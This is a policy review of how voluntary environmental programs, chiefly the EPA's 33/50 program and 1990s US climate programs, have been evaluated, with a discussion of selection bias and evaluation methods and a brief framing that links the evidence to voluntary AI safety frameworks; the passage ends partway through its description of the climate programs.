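# Voluntary environmental programs launched without a disaster, and what their results predict for AI safety frameworks

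## What voluntary environmental programs are and how their effects are measured

In a voluntary environmental program, firms promise environmental action that the law does not require. A government agency, a trade association, or both together can run one. Members usually pledge to cut some kind of pollution or to save energy, and in return they get public recognition, technical advice or a better relationship with regulators. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) traces the approach to Japan in the 1960s and Europe in the 1970s. The United States adopted its first voluntary pollution prevention program only in 1991, but the number then grew quickly. *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004) counted more than 50 federal programs. A survey the following year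 found 87 at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone, up from 28 in 1996, according to *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007).

Most of these programs deal with pollutants that no law yet controls and that would be hard to pass new laws on. Supporters, often from industry, consider the programs a faster and more flexible way to control pollution than legislation, while some environmental groups see them as a way to delay binding rules. The two sides sometimes draw opposite conclusions about the same program, and Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that poor information is part of the reason.

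Most of the US programs also began without being forced by a disaster. Their record is therefore of some interest outside environmental policy, for instance to anyone judging the safety frameworks that leading AI companies wrote before any major accident.

### Who sets the terms, and what backs them

The usual way to sort voluntary programs is by who sets the terms. In a unilateral program, industry sets them alone, as McDonald's did when it replaced its Styrofoam clamshell boxes with paper packaging. A trade association can do the same for a whole industry. In a public voluntary program, an agency writes the terms and invites firms to accept them. The best-studied case is the EPA's 33/50 program, which asked firms to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. In a negotiated agreement, government and industry bargain over the terms. In 1995, for example, Germany's main industry associations promised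 to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would hold off on an energy tax, according to *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009).

Negotiated agreements are the closest to regulation. Governments firmly expect the other party to comply and often maintain a threat to regulate, and a few agreements are binding contracts. For that reason, the political scientist Kathryn Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, warns against applying results from one kind of program to another. The results of a legally binding Dutch covenant may reveal little about a program that invites firms to join but lets them ignore the invitation.

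Vidovic and Khanna instead sort programs by what a firm stands to gain or lose. Sometimes an agency offers a reward or threatens a penalty. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a firm with a certificate of good conduct can delay inspections and possible fines. Sometimes the threat comes from a disaster, as when the US chemical industry founded Responsible Care after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Many programs have neither a reward nor a threat, and Vidovic and Khanna put almost all US federal and state programs in this group.

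These categories are not always easy to separate. A certificate of appreciation can count as a small carrot, and firms can fear regulation that no agency has announced. A non-crisis program, meaning one that did not begin as a response to a particular disaster in the industry, can still have a stick in the form of a credible threat of regulation.

### Does a disaster have to come first?

This report tests the claim that self-regulation tends to be weak when it begins before an accident. Self-regulation here means that firms follow rules that they or their trade association write and apply.

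The management scholars Barnett and King make the best theoretical case for the claim in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They argue that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery. Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful firm from a careless one, so one firm's error hurts the others too. They cite a study of drug recalls in which one company's recall pushed down a portfolio of 50 rival stocks by 1%. In the car industry, when Ford or Chrysler issued a recall, General Motors lost more than the recalling company did. A major crisis makes this dependence worse and more obvious. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's self-regulator, said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". In his slides, James Ellis of the same institute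 lists "shared crisis" first among the reasons its system works.

Supporting examples from other industries are easy to find but less directly relevant than they seem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many industries brought in rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, and gives the example of US drug approval, which became mandatory after a 1937 medicine killed more than 100 people. That example concerns law, so it applies to voluntary programs only by analogy. The paper also describes an exception. In 1926, aviation leaders championed federal safety rules because they thought flying would not be profitable without them.

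Some voluntary programs also began without a disaster. Barnett and King mention hoteliers at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development when it threatened the scenery but had not yet ruined it. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines six historical efforts, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was prominent, which doesn't require a catastrophe, and when government looked ready to step in. Loke calls the sample small and the lessons uncertain.

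The claim combines two propositions. The first is that crises cause firms to organize, and the historical cases are mostly evidence about this one. The second is that programs founded without a crisis change conduct less than programs founded after one. Testing the second requires measuring both kinds of program, but the comparison is confounded because many programs founded without a disaster also lack penalties, outside checks and a regulatory threat. If such a program fails, the missing disaster may not be the cause. Segerson (2018), reviewing research on regulatory threats, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them, so the lack of a strong threat could also explain these failures.

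### Why firms join, and why joining need not change anything

Harrison lists three commercial reasons for firms to volunteer: to save money, for example on energy or wasted materials; to satisfy customers, investors, lenders or workers; and to head off regulation or legal liability. Morgenstern and colleagues add that firms can get hands-on experience with a new problem before regulators set any rules.

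Avoiding regulation seems to be a major reason firms join voluntary programs. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. Innes and Sam (2008), studying the 33/50 program, found evidence that firms volunteered to get lighter enforcement, deter boycotts and pre-empt regulation. They found no evidence that firms volunteered to attract "green" customers.

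None of these motives guarantees that a member will cut pollution. A simple model shows why. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not an estimate for any real program. Suppose a firm compares the following:

- *M*, the benefit of membership, and *J*, the cost of joining;
- *c*, the cost of abatement, that is, of actually cutting pollution;
- *s*, the money the firm itself saves by abating;
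- *p*, the chance that someone exposes a member that has done nothing;
- *L*, the firm's loss if that happens.

The firm joins if *M* > *J*. It abates only if *s* + *pL* > *c*.

*M* is absent from the second condition because a member that doesn't abate also gets the benefits of membership until it is exposed. Suppose abatement costs 10 and saves 3, and exposure causes a loss of 20. If the chance of exposure is 10%, abating is worth 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5, which is less than it costs. Suppose also that *M* exceeds *J* by more than 2, so that joining is worthwhile even after subtracting the expected loss from exposure. The firm then joins but doesn't abate. Abating becomes worthwhile only when the chance of exposure exceeds (10 − 3) / 20, or 35%.

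As a rough illustration of what a disaster might do, if public anger doubles the loss from exposure to 40, the threshold falls to 17.5%. Independent checks of members' claims would instead raise the chance of exposure, but members can leave. With the original loss of 20 and a 40% chance of exposure, staying idle costs an expected 8 and abating costs a net 7, so a firm will quit if it values membership at less than 7 above the cost of joining. Strict checks can therefore shrink a program instead of getting its members to abate, unless membership is valuable or staying outside is costly.

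The abatement condition leaves out a motive that firms often cite, heading off regulation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups struggle to provide benefits that members enjoy whether or not they contribute, and avoiding regulation is such a benefit. Suppose regulation would cost each of 100 firms 50, and one firm's abatement lowers the chance of regulation by one percentage point. The industry as a whole gains 50 from that abatement, against a net cost of 7, but the firm itself gains only 0.5, so each firm waits for the others to act. Olson's remedy was a selective incentive, a private reward or penalty that depends on contributing.

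A firm free-rides when it benefits from others' efforts without doing its share. It can do this by staying out of a program, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho point out that it can also do this as a member. They distinguish substantive cooperation, in which a member changes its operations and its performance improves, from symbolic cooperation, in which a firm joins but its performance does not improve. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI, using "symbolic compliance" for voluntary codes that leave a company's core practices unchanged.

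The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented exceptions to Olson's logic in communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and aquifers without a government compelling them. Barnett and King explain that this worked where users could negotiate common rules, see whether others followed them, and enforce them. Industry programs often fall short on enforcement, partly because antitrust law limits what a trade association can do to its members. King and Lenox warn in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that without explicit sanctions, opportunism can overcome the pressure members put on one another.

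Weak enforcement also affects who joins. Firms with bad records gain the most from a better reputation, and if a program neither screens applicants nor expels members, they can get one with little effort. The program then attracts poorer performers, which economists call adverse selection. Other programs may attract firms that were already reducing their pollution and want credit for it. In both cases, members differ from non-members before the program has done anything, which makes its effect hard to measure.

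### Measuring an effect

Harrison describes three ways to measure a program's effect. The easiest is to measure change since a reference year. It is harder to compare results with what would have happened without the program (business as usual), and hardest to compare them with the results of another policy, such as regulation. Sponsors tend to report the easiest measure, which can greatly overstate a program's effect. Emissions may already have been falling, and when the reference year is before the launch, members get credit for cuts made before the program began.

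Often the data do not support even that much. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all. US researchers have better data on toxic chemicals, because plants must by law report their releases of listed substances to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), whether or not they belong to a voluntary program. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a change in estimation method can look like a drop in releases. But members and non-members report under the same rules, and members cannot choose to disclose only their good years.

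The main difficulty would remain with perfect data. For each plant there are two possible outcomes: its emissions as a member, *Y*(1), and its emissions as a non-member, *Y*(0). The program's effect on that plant is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and nobody ever observes both. What members would have emitted had the program not existed is called the counterfactual, and every method of evaluation is a way of estimating it. If researchers just compare the average member with the average non-member, they get

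observed gap = effect on members + [average *Y*(0) of members − average *Y*(0) of non-members].

The part in square brackets is selection bias, which arises because participants already differ from nonparticipants. Assigning membership by lottery would make this bias zero on average. No agency did that for the programs covered here, so researchers have to reduce the bias in other ways.

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The figures are average emissions per plant, in tonnes a year.

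| Group | Before the program | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 140 | −60 |
| All non-members | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Non-members similar to members | 200 | 150 | −50 |

Difference-in-differences estimates a program's effect by taking the change in emissions among members and subtracting the change among non-members over the same period. In this example, members cut emissions by 60 tonnes, or 30%, and non-members cut theirs by 20 tonnes, so the estimated effect is a cut of 60 − 20 = 40 tonnes. The members' cut alone doesn't measure the effect, and neither does the fact that they still pollute more than non-members. Subtracting the changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as plant size, as long as the two would have changed by the same amount without the program.

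That assumption looks poor here, because big plants have more to cut. Matching deals with this by comparing each member with a non-member that resembles it in size, industry and other observed traits. The program's estimated effect shrinks to 60 − 50 = 10 tonnes, or 5% of members' original emissions, when members are compared with the matched plants. If members had already ordered equipment that would save those 10 tonnes, the true effect is zero, but readers couldn't tell that from the table.

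A plant that joined rarely has an exact match on every trait among those that didn't, so Morgenstern and colleagues used propensity score matching. This method combines the observed traits into one number, the estimated likelihood of joining, and pairs participants with nonparticipants that have similar scores. They then compared the change in energy spending between the two plants in each pair. Growth was a particular problem because fast-growing plants were more likely to join and growth raises energy use. An imperfect adjustment for growth could therefore make a useful program look useless or even harmful.

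Matching can adjust only for differences between firms that researchers can observe. Selection models try to account for unobserved differences, such as a manager's private enthusiasm for the environment. One equation predicts which firms join, and a second models emissions with a correction term derived from the first. To do this convincingly, researchers need a variable that affects whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on its emissions. Morgenstern and colleagues tried the distance to the nearest EPA regional office and local membership of an environmental organization. Vidovic and Khanna's candidates included whether the EPA had invited the parent company in its first round of letters.

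When such variables predict joining poorly, the method can produce badly wrong estimates, as it did for Morgenstern and colleagues. Their selection model estimated that a single program had cut electricity spending by 76% among plants that joined in one year and raised it by 82% among those that joined in another. They did not believe these estimates and relied on the matched comparison instead.

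Unobserved differences between members and non-members can bias the estimated effect in either direction. Firms that face the lowest costs tend to volunteer first, and since they might have acted anyway, a naive comparison overstates the program's effect. Harrison also reports the opposite argument, from research on home energy conservation in the 1980s, that people who joined subsidized schemes may have been those who would have done least on their own. In that case, the comparison understates the effect. She thinks overstatement is more likely for programs that offer recognition and no subsidy. Other laws can also distort the comparison. If a ban is about to remove a chemical that members use more than non-members do, the reduction caused by the ban will seem to be the program's effect.

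### What "no statistically significant effect" means

Many evaluations find no statistically significant effect. By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant if a result at least that far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. An estimate can miss that mark because the effect is tiny or because the data are too noisy to pin down a large one. The finding therefore doesn't show that the program did nothing, though readers often take it that way.

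We can tell these apart by looking at the range of effects consistent with the data. In one version of their analysis, Vidovic and Khanna estimated the effect of a plant's participation on the logarithm of its emissions at −0.563, with a standard error of 0.418. This corresponds to a cut of about 43%, holding the previous year's emissions fixed, with a 95% confidence interval from a cut of about 75% to an increase of about 29%. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it does not show that participation had no effect. The interval is wide partly because only 126 of the 2,034 plants in the sample had committed themselves. In another version, which accounted for government inspections, the estimate was −0.836 and was significant at the 5% level. Vidovic and Khanna still concluded that participation was not associated with lower emissions, which is a firmer conclusion than these particular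 estimates support.

Morgenstern and colleagues had a more informative null result. They estimated that two federal climate programs changed members' spending on fuel and electricity by no more than 10%, and probably by less than 5%. The programs may have had a small benefit, but not the large ones that the sponsoring agencies had reported.

A statistically significant result can also make a program look more effective than it is. A researcher who tests 20 ineffective programs at the 5% level should expect about one to show a significant effect by chance, and with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant.

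Comparing members with non-members, however precisely, also cannot detect a program's effect on non-members. Harrison suggests that some firms outside a program may take it as a sign of coming regulation and cut their emissions too. If non-members respond as strongly as members, the measured difference is zero even though the program has reduced pollution.

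## The 33/50 program and the fall in toxic releases

The 33/50 program, launched in February 1991, was the EPA's first formal attempt to get firms to cut pollution voluntarily. It was named for its targets, which were to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. (Transfers are shipments of waste to other sites for treatment, storage or disposal.) Releases fell roughly on schedule, but economists still disagree about how much of the decline the program caused.

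### What the EPA asked for and what it offered

The 17 chemicals included benzene, toluene, chloroform, and compounds of lead and mercury. According to Arora and Cason (1994), in *Resources*, the EPA chose them because they were highly toxic, industry produced them in large volumes, and firms seemed able to prevent the pollution at its source. About 70% of the releases went into the air.

The EPA wrote to chief executives in waves, beginning with the companies that released the most. Accounts of the first wave's size range from 509 to 600 companies. By 1995 the agency had invited 10,167 firms, according to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008). Only 1,294 joined, about one in eight, but they accounted for 58.8% of the 1990 releases. Persuasion seems to have helped. Arora and Cason found that participation reached 60% among the first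 companies invited, which the EPA had consulted extensively, and stayed below 15% among companies it approached later. The early invitees were also bigger polluters, so contact with the agency may not explain the whole difference.

Firms did not have to promise much to join. The 50% cut was a national goal, and the EPA set no targets for individual firms. Members had to file a plan, and more than 82% included specific targets. The EPA could not enforce those targets, and firms could leave without penalty. In return, the agency named members in its annual reports and sent them a Certificate of Appreciation. Firms that eliminated their releases of the 17 chemicals, or cut them by more than 100 million pounds, got another certificate. The EPA also ran workshops and shared technical information. Innes and Sam doubt that the publicity was worth much, since even a researcher had to make an effort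 to identify the members.

The EPA recognized a parent company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, and at some member companies no plant made its own commitment. This has caused evaluators a lot of trouble, because "member" can mean either a company that made a pledge or a plant that did.

### A disclosure law that followed Bhopal

33/50 counts as a non-crisis program. But to measure its progress, the EPA took the 1988 baseline and every later figure from the Toxics Release Inventory, which came from a law Congress passed after the Bhopal disaster.

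Arora and Cason describe the 1984 Bhopal disaster as a catalyst for the federal Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 1986. The disaster, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant, killed more than 2,500 people and permanently disabled about 50,000. Americans who lived near chemical plants wanted to know what those plants were emitting, and they began to campaign for local right-to-know laws. The federal act made manufacturing plants report their releases and transfers of more than 320 toxic chemicals every year. A movement for workers' right to know about chemicals, which had begun in the late 1970s, also contributed, so some kind of disclosure law might have passed without Bhopal.

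Disclosure put pressure on firms before they had any program to join. Monsanto learned from the first TRI data that it was one of the largest polluters and pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992, although it was not violating any environmental standard. Citizen groups then bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that named the top ten corporate polluters of land, water and air. Firms featured prominently in the ad went directly to the EPA and promised to do better. Arora and Cason say the 33/50 program was one result of this new willingness to act.

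This history makes 33/50 an imperfect test of what firms do without a disaster. Any reduction in pollution from the program may be partly due to a disclosure rule that a disaster helped produce, so an industry without such a rule could not count on the same result. If the program did not reduce pollution, then even reliable public data did not make up for the lack of penalties.

The firms also had some reason to fear regulation if voluntary cuts fell short, although Vidovic and Khanna class 33/50 as a program with no carrot or stick. While the program was getting under way, the lawyer E. Lynn Grayson reported in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (1992) that the EPA intended to use new TRI data on pollution prevention to decide whether a voluntary approach could succeed or whether it needed to rely more on enforcement. According to Grayson, companies worried that the agency would use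 the same data to justify compulsory changes to their manufacturing processes.

The TRI also had large gaps. A plant had to report a chemical only if it made, imported or processed at least 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used at least 10,000 pounds in some other way. A plant that falls below the threshold can drop out of the data while still releasing the chemical. For 1989, 22,569 plants reported 5.7 billion pounds of releases and transfers. Grayson's editors estimated unreported emissions at about 400 billion pounds a year, more than 95% of the total.

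### The EPA's claim, and what else was pushing releases down

By the EPA's account, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. Innes and Sam report EPA figures showing that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by more than 52% between 1990 and 1996, while releases of other TRI chemicals fell by 25.3%. Members cut their releases of the 17 by 59.3% and non-members by 42.9%.

The headline result overstates what the program achieved, partly because the EPA counted cuts from 1988 but did not invite companies to join until 1991. According to Arora and Cason, releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 16% by 1990, about half of the interim target and almost a third of the final one. Releases and transfers of other TRI chemicals fell by 24% over the same two years, so the causes of the early cuts were not specific to the chemicals the EPA later chose.

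Critics suspected that firms joined to claim credit for these early cuts. The evidence conflicts. In the sample that Innes and Sam used, members' toxicity-weighted releases fell by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990 and non-members' by 35.5%, so members had less of a head start. The averages in *Sensitivity Analysis*, a supplement by Vidovic and Khanna (2011), imply the reverse, with releases measured in pounds falling by about 24% for members and 12% for non-members. Both samples consist of publicly traded companies. The answer seems to depend on how researchers weight the chemicals, or on exactly which companies they include.

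Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol already provided for their phase-out. Firms had to give them up whether or not they joined 33/50. The two made up less than 15% of the 1988 releases, so excluding them changes the national result only modestly, from a 52% fall between 1990 and 1996 to a fall of a little over 45%. Excluding them can matter much more when comparing members with non-members. Suppose, for illustration, that the two chemicals made up 20% of members' releases and 5% of non-members'. The phase-out alone would then cut members' releases by 15 percentage points more than non-members', and an evaluator who ignored it would wrongly credit that difference to the program.

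The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments also required the EPA to set limits on toxic air emissions from industrial plants. According to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018), the agency issued five of the most expensive first-round rules between 1995 and 2000, so they mostly took effect after 33/50 had ended. But firms could prepare for them earlier, and Vidovic and Khanna point out that a plant that cut its hazardous air pollutants would have reduced its 33/50 releases too, even without the program. Firms could get more time to comply with some of the Clean Air Act's requirements through the Early Reductions Program, a separate and enforceable EPA scheme, and Arora and Cason note that cuts documented there also counted toward 33/50.

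The best national evidence in the EPA's favor is that the 17 chemicals, which had been falling more slowly than other TRI chemicals until 1990, then began falling faster. Between 1990 and 1991 they fell by 21% and the others by only 8%, and in 1992 they fell four times as fast as the others. Arora and Cason conclude that the program changed what firms did. The ozone phase-out covers only two of the 17 chemicals. But the 1991 drop came very early in the program. Most firms received their invitations in July of that year or later, and Innes and Sam look for effects only from 1992 onward because they consider participation to have started so late in 1991.

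Arora and Cason also found that non-members started cutting the 17 chemicals faster. They interpret this as a spillover, since cleaner substitutes had become easier for everyone to buy. But something other than the program could equally have led all firms to make cuts. Researchers couldn't tell from national totals which explanation was right, so they compared members with similar non-members.

### Six evaluations

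Two researchers named Khanna have studied the 33/50 program. Madhu Khanna, writing with Lisa Damon and later with Xiang Bi, mostly found that it worked, while Neha Khanna, writing with Martina Vidovic, mostly found that it did not.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied US chemical firms and corrected for members having chosen to join. They found that firms had strong incentives to participate because they might gain public recognition and avoid legal liability and the costs of mandatory regulation. They also estimated that the program had reduced members' releases. Innes and Sam report that estimate as a little under 19%.

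In a 2007 paper, Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued that that effect disappears once the analysis includes year effects, which capture anything that moves all firms' releases up or down in a given year, such as growing public attention to the TRI. If releases are falling everywhere, leaving out year effects can make the general decline look like the result of a program that was running at the time.

The ozone-depleting chemicals were another problem. In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) reported that leaving out these two chemicals reversed the favorable result for the chemical industry, even though they were a small part of the national total. Gamper-Rabindran also noted that firms may have reduced their releases by recycling more, whereas the EPA had hoped they would stop generating the waste. One weakness of the analysis is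 that, for lack of better data, Gamper-Rabindran assumed that every plant of a member company took part, although most of those plants had made no commitment.

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. They included year effects, adjusted for permanent differences between firms, and used a selection model like the one described earlier to correct for unobserved reasons for joining. They estimated that by 1995 participation had cut members' releases by more than 45% of the 1990 level, the largest of the early estimates. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year.

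This number is hard to reconcile with the EPA's totals. If members' releases fell by 59% by 1996 and the program accounts for 45 points of that, everything else (the TRI, the ozone phase-out, the coming air rules) accounts for only about 14 points. Yet non-members, which were subject to everything else but not the program, cut their releases by 43%. Both figures can be right only if members would have cut far less than non-members without the program. The selection correction suggests this, and it is consistent with the theory. But in Innes and Sam's own sample, the average member cut its releases by 50% between 1991 and 1995 and the average non-member by 34%, a gap of only 16 points, so much of the 45% seems to rest on the statistical model. The effect is also concentrated in a single year, as one would expect if some firms joined with cuts already planned.

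Innes and Sam's other main finding is that joining the program reduced regulatory scrutiny, although the EPA had promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", with no relief from inspections for members and no extra scrutiny for non-members. The share of members' plants that received at least one Clean Air Act inspection in a given year fell from 32.3% in 1989–91 to 30.2% in 1992–95, while the share for non-members' plants rose from 25.4% to 28.2%. After adjusting for size, pollution and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37% and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Firms with a recent enforcement action against them were also about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

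Arora and Cason had earlier reached a different conclusion about favoritism. Of the 23 companies that the EPA fined in 1993 under another law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, they found that eight were 33/50 members and that those eight received the highest fines. However, members tended to be large companies, and 23 companies are too few to adjust for size. The evidence from inspections is better, and it suggests that regulators did reward members, despite what the EPA said. If inspectors used the time they saved to inspect non-members, those firms would also have had a reason to cut pollution, and the gap between the two groups would understate the program's effect.

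Vidovic and Khanna instead compared plants within member companies. A company got its certificate regardless of which of its plants had signed up, so a plant gained nothing extra by committing. They reasoned that any difference between committed and uncommitted plants would show what a pledge achieves without a reward. In the sample described earlier, 126 of 2,034 plants at 197 publicly owned member firms had committed. Only one of the three main estimates showed a statistically significant cut.

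The supplement weakens that one significant estimate. A plant preparing for the new air rules might change its total toxic releases and its share of hazardous air pollutants along with its 33/50 releases. When Vidovic and Khanna allowed for this, all three estimates shrank, to cuts of between 10% and 31%, and none was significant. They also found no significant effect when they weighted releases by toxicity, but those estimates are very imprecise. In one version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of more than 99% to an increase to three and a half times the original level.

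A more basic problem is that the 1,908 comparison plants belonged to companies that had themselves joined 33/50. If a company responded by cutting releases at all of its plants, including those that had sent nothing to the EPA, this comparison would show no effect even though the program had worked. Vidovic and Khanna's result is therefore stronger evidence about whether a plant's own pledge matters than about the program as a whole.

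Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used information on which plants had committed, but they compared those plants with all others, whoever owned them. They found that committed plants reduced their releases significantly faster between 1988 and 1995. The estimated effect shrank when they used company membership instead, as dilution would produce. Only about 16% of the plants in the EPA's full data on member companies had made their own commitment, so counting them all as participants averages the committed plants with a much larger number that may have done nothing new.

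### How the comparison group changes the answer

Vidovic and Khanna report percentage cuts between 1991 and 1995 for several groups of firms and plants, without adjusting for differences between the groups. The figures show that the comparison between members and non-members depends heavily on which firms or plants represent the non-members.

| Who is compared | Participants' cut | Non-participants' cut | Gap (points) |
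|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly owned firms in the study sample (197 and 171) | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |
| All invited firms with EPA data (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
| Plants of publicly owned member firms (126 and 1,908) | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 |
| Plants of all member firms (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 |
| Plants regardless of the owner's membership (792 and 7,791) | 50.9% | 38.6% | 12.3 |

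At the firm level, members cut their releases by similar amounts in both samples, 42.4% and 41.8%. Almost all of the difference between the samples comes from the non-members. Publicly owned non-members cut theirs by 43.6%, slightly more than members did, while non-members as a whole cut theirs by 30.4%.

Each comparison has an argument in its favor. Publicly owned non-members resemble the typical member more closely. They have shareholders and a public profile, so they probably felt similar pressure from the TRI. If so, the 11.4-point gap partly reflects the difference between prominent and obscure companies rather than the program's effect. But 171 firms are a small, selective group out of more than 6,000, and Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that their sample may not be representative. Prominent non-members are also the most likely to have taken the program as a warning and acted on it without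 joining.

Even if 33/50 caused all of the larger gap, it would account for less than a fifth of the national decline, unless it also caused many of the cuts by non-members. Members produced about 59% of releases, so an extra cut of 11.4 percentage points among them would lower the national total by roughly 7 points. On the same figures, total releases fell by about 37%.

The results also depend on how researchers add up the cuts. Innes and Sam's averages of 50% and 34% count every firm equally and weight chemicals by toxicity. Vidovic and Khanna's percentages for publicly owned firms are based on each group's combined pounds, which a few huge emitters can dominate. A program that changed many medium-sized polluters but few of the largest would look effective on the first measure but not on the second.

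The results also vary with statistical technique. Vidovic and Khanna repeated their analysis on the 8,583 plants in the last row of the table, ignoring whether the parent company had joined, and still found no significant effect despite the 12-point gap. When they applied Bi and Khanna's estimation method to their own data, commitment was associated with higher releases, the opposite of Bi and Khanna's result, though only at the weak 10% significance level. Because the two teams used the same database and technique but got opposite signs, small decisions about which plants to include must have a large effect on the estimates.

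The evidence on whether 33/50 reduced releases is therefore mixed. Khanna and Damon, Innes and Sam, and Bi and Khanna found that it did. Gamper-Rabindran found that it did not, as did Vidovic and Khanna in two papers, but none of these negative studies rules out a moderate benefit. The positive studies are more convincing evidence that the program had some effect than of how large the effect was, and the very large estimates look doubtful.

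### After 1995

The EPA had always meant the program to be temporary and ended it in 1995. If members had cut releases only for public recognition, one might expect their releases to rise again once the certificates stopped. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, tested this with TRI data on more than 20,000 plants through 2013. They compared the change in toxicity-weighted releases from a 1988–1990 baseline at committed plants with the change at other plants.

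They found lasting differences, but their three methods gave very different estimates of the size. They read these log-scale estimates directly as percentages, which exaggerates the larger ones. For example, the paper reports a coefficient of −0.666 as a 66% cut, but it corresponds to about 49%. The table shows the converted figures.

| Method | 1991–1995 | 1996–2004 | 2005–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
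| Difference-in-differences | 22% | 28% | 24% |
| The same, using first-wave invitations to predict participation | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Model that includes the previous year's releases | 7% | 11% | 5% (not significant) |

The last method fails a standard validity test, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. In the simplest version, the differences between the three periods are not statistically significant, so members kept their lead after 1995 but did not clearly extend it.

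The second method assumes that being in the first wave of invitations affected a plant's releases only by making it more likely to join. Hoang and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that the EPA picked the first companies from *Fortune* magazine's rankings, not for their emissions. But Innes and Sam, as well as Vidovic and Khanna, say the EPA started with the companies that released the most of the 17 chemicals. If they are right, the larger estimates in the table are unreliable, since releases from first-wave plants may have followed a different trend from the start, perhaps because the worst polluters faced the most public pressure.

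The results for other chemicals raise a similar doubt. Committed plants also cut their releases of TRI chemicals that 33/50 had never covered, by about 10% more than other plants during the program, 23% more in 1996–2004 and 44% more in 2005–2013. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to habits and skills that firms acquired in the program. That would be an odd program effect, though, because the gap is widest for chemicals nobody had pledged to cut and in years when the program had been over for at least a decade. Companies that were going to become cleaner anyway would produce the same pattern.

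Hoang and colleagues tried to trace the mechanism by counting source reduction activities, which are changes that reduce the waste a plant generates, such as redesigning a process or switching raw materials. For the 17 chemicals, committed plants reported 0.6 more of these activities than other plants during the program, 0.1 more in 1996–2004, and no more after that. This could fit with a lasting drop in releases, because plants usually keep a redesigned process. For the other chemicals, the difference shrank more slowly, from 1.9 to 1.0 to 0.4 over the same periods.

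The comparison assumes that the two groups were on similar paths before 1991, and Hoang and colleagues support this by showing that both reported almost no source reduction in those years. But according to Grayson, reporting source reduction was optional until the 1991 reporting year, so the counts may be near zero because most plants left that section of the form blank. If so, nobody knows whether the future members were already doing more source reduction than the other plants.

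## Climate Challenge, Climate Wise and the 1605(b) emissions registry

In the 1990s, US climate policy consisted largely of voluntary programs. Researchers have studied three of them closely: Climate Challenge, for electric utilities; Climate Wise, for other industries; and the 1605(b) registry, where any organization could report cuts in its greenhouse gas emissions. These studies mostly found small effects or none. The main exception is a finding that utilities that joined Climate Challenge at the start did better than non-members.

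### What the programs required

*Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009) describes Climate Challenge as the Clinton administration's response to its failure to get an energy tax through Congress in 1993. By ratifying the UN climate convention in 1992, the United States had committed to policies aimed at returning emissions to 1990 levels.

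The Department of Energy and the utilities' trade associations signed a general memorandum on Earth Day 1994, and utilities began signing their own agreements the next year. The 124 agreements eventually signed covered more than 650 utilities and 71% of the country's generating capacity. Each utility promised to act on its emissions, report every year and discuss its progress with the department. It could choose from six kinds of commitment. The strictest was to bring emissions below their 1990 level by 2000. The loosest were to pay for specific projects or contribute to an industry initiative, and a utility could do either while its own emissions rose. Members could leave at any time, and those that stayed but missed their targets faced no penalty.

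The EPA set up Climate Wise in 1993 for industrial firms other than utilities. A firm had to estimate its baseline emissions for the year it joined or any earlier year back to 1990. It also had to list the actions it would take, set a goal for 2000 and report its progress. In return it got public recognition and free telephone advice from energy experts. More than 600 firms had joined by the program's peak, and around 2000 the EPA folded it into Energy Star, its energy-efficiency program.

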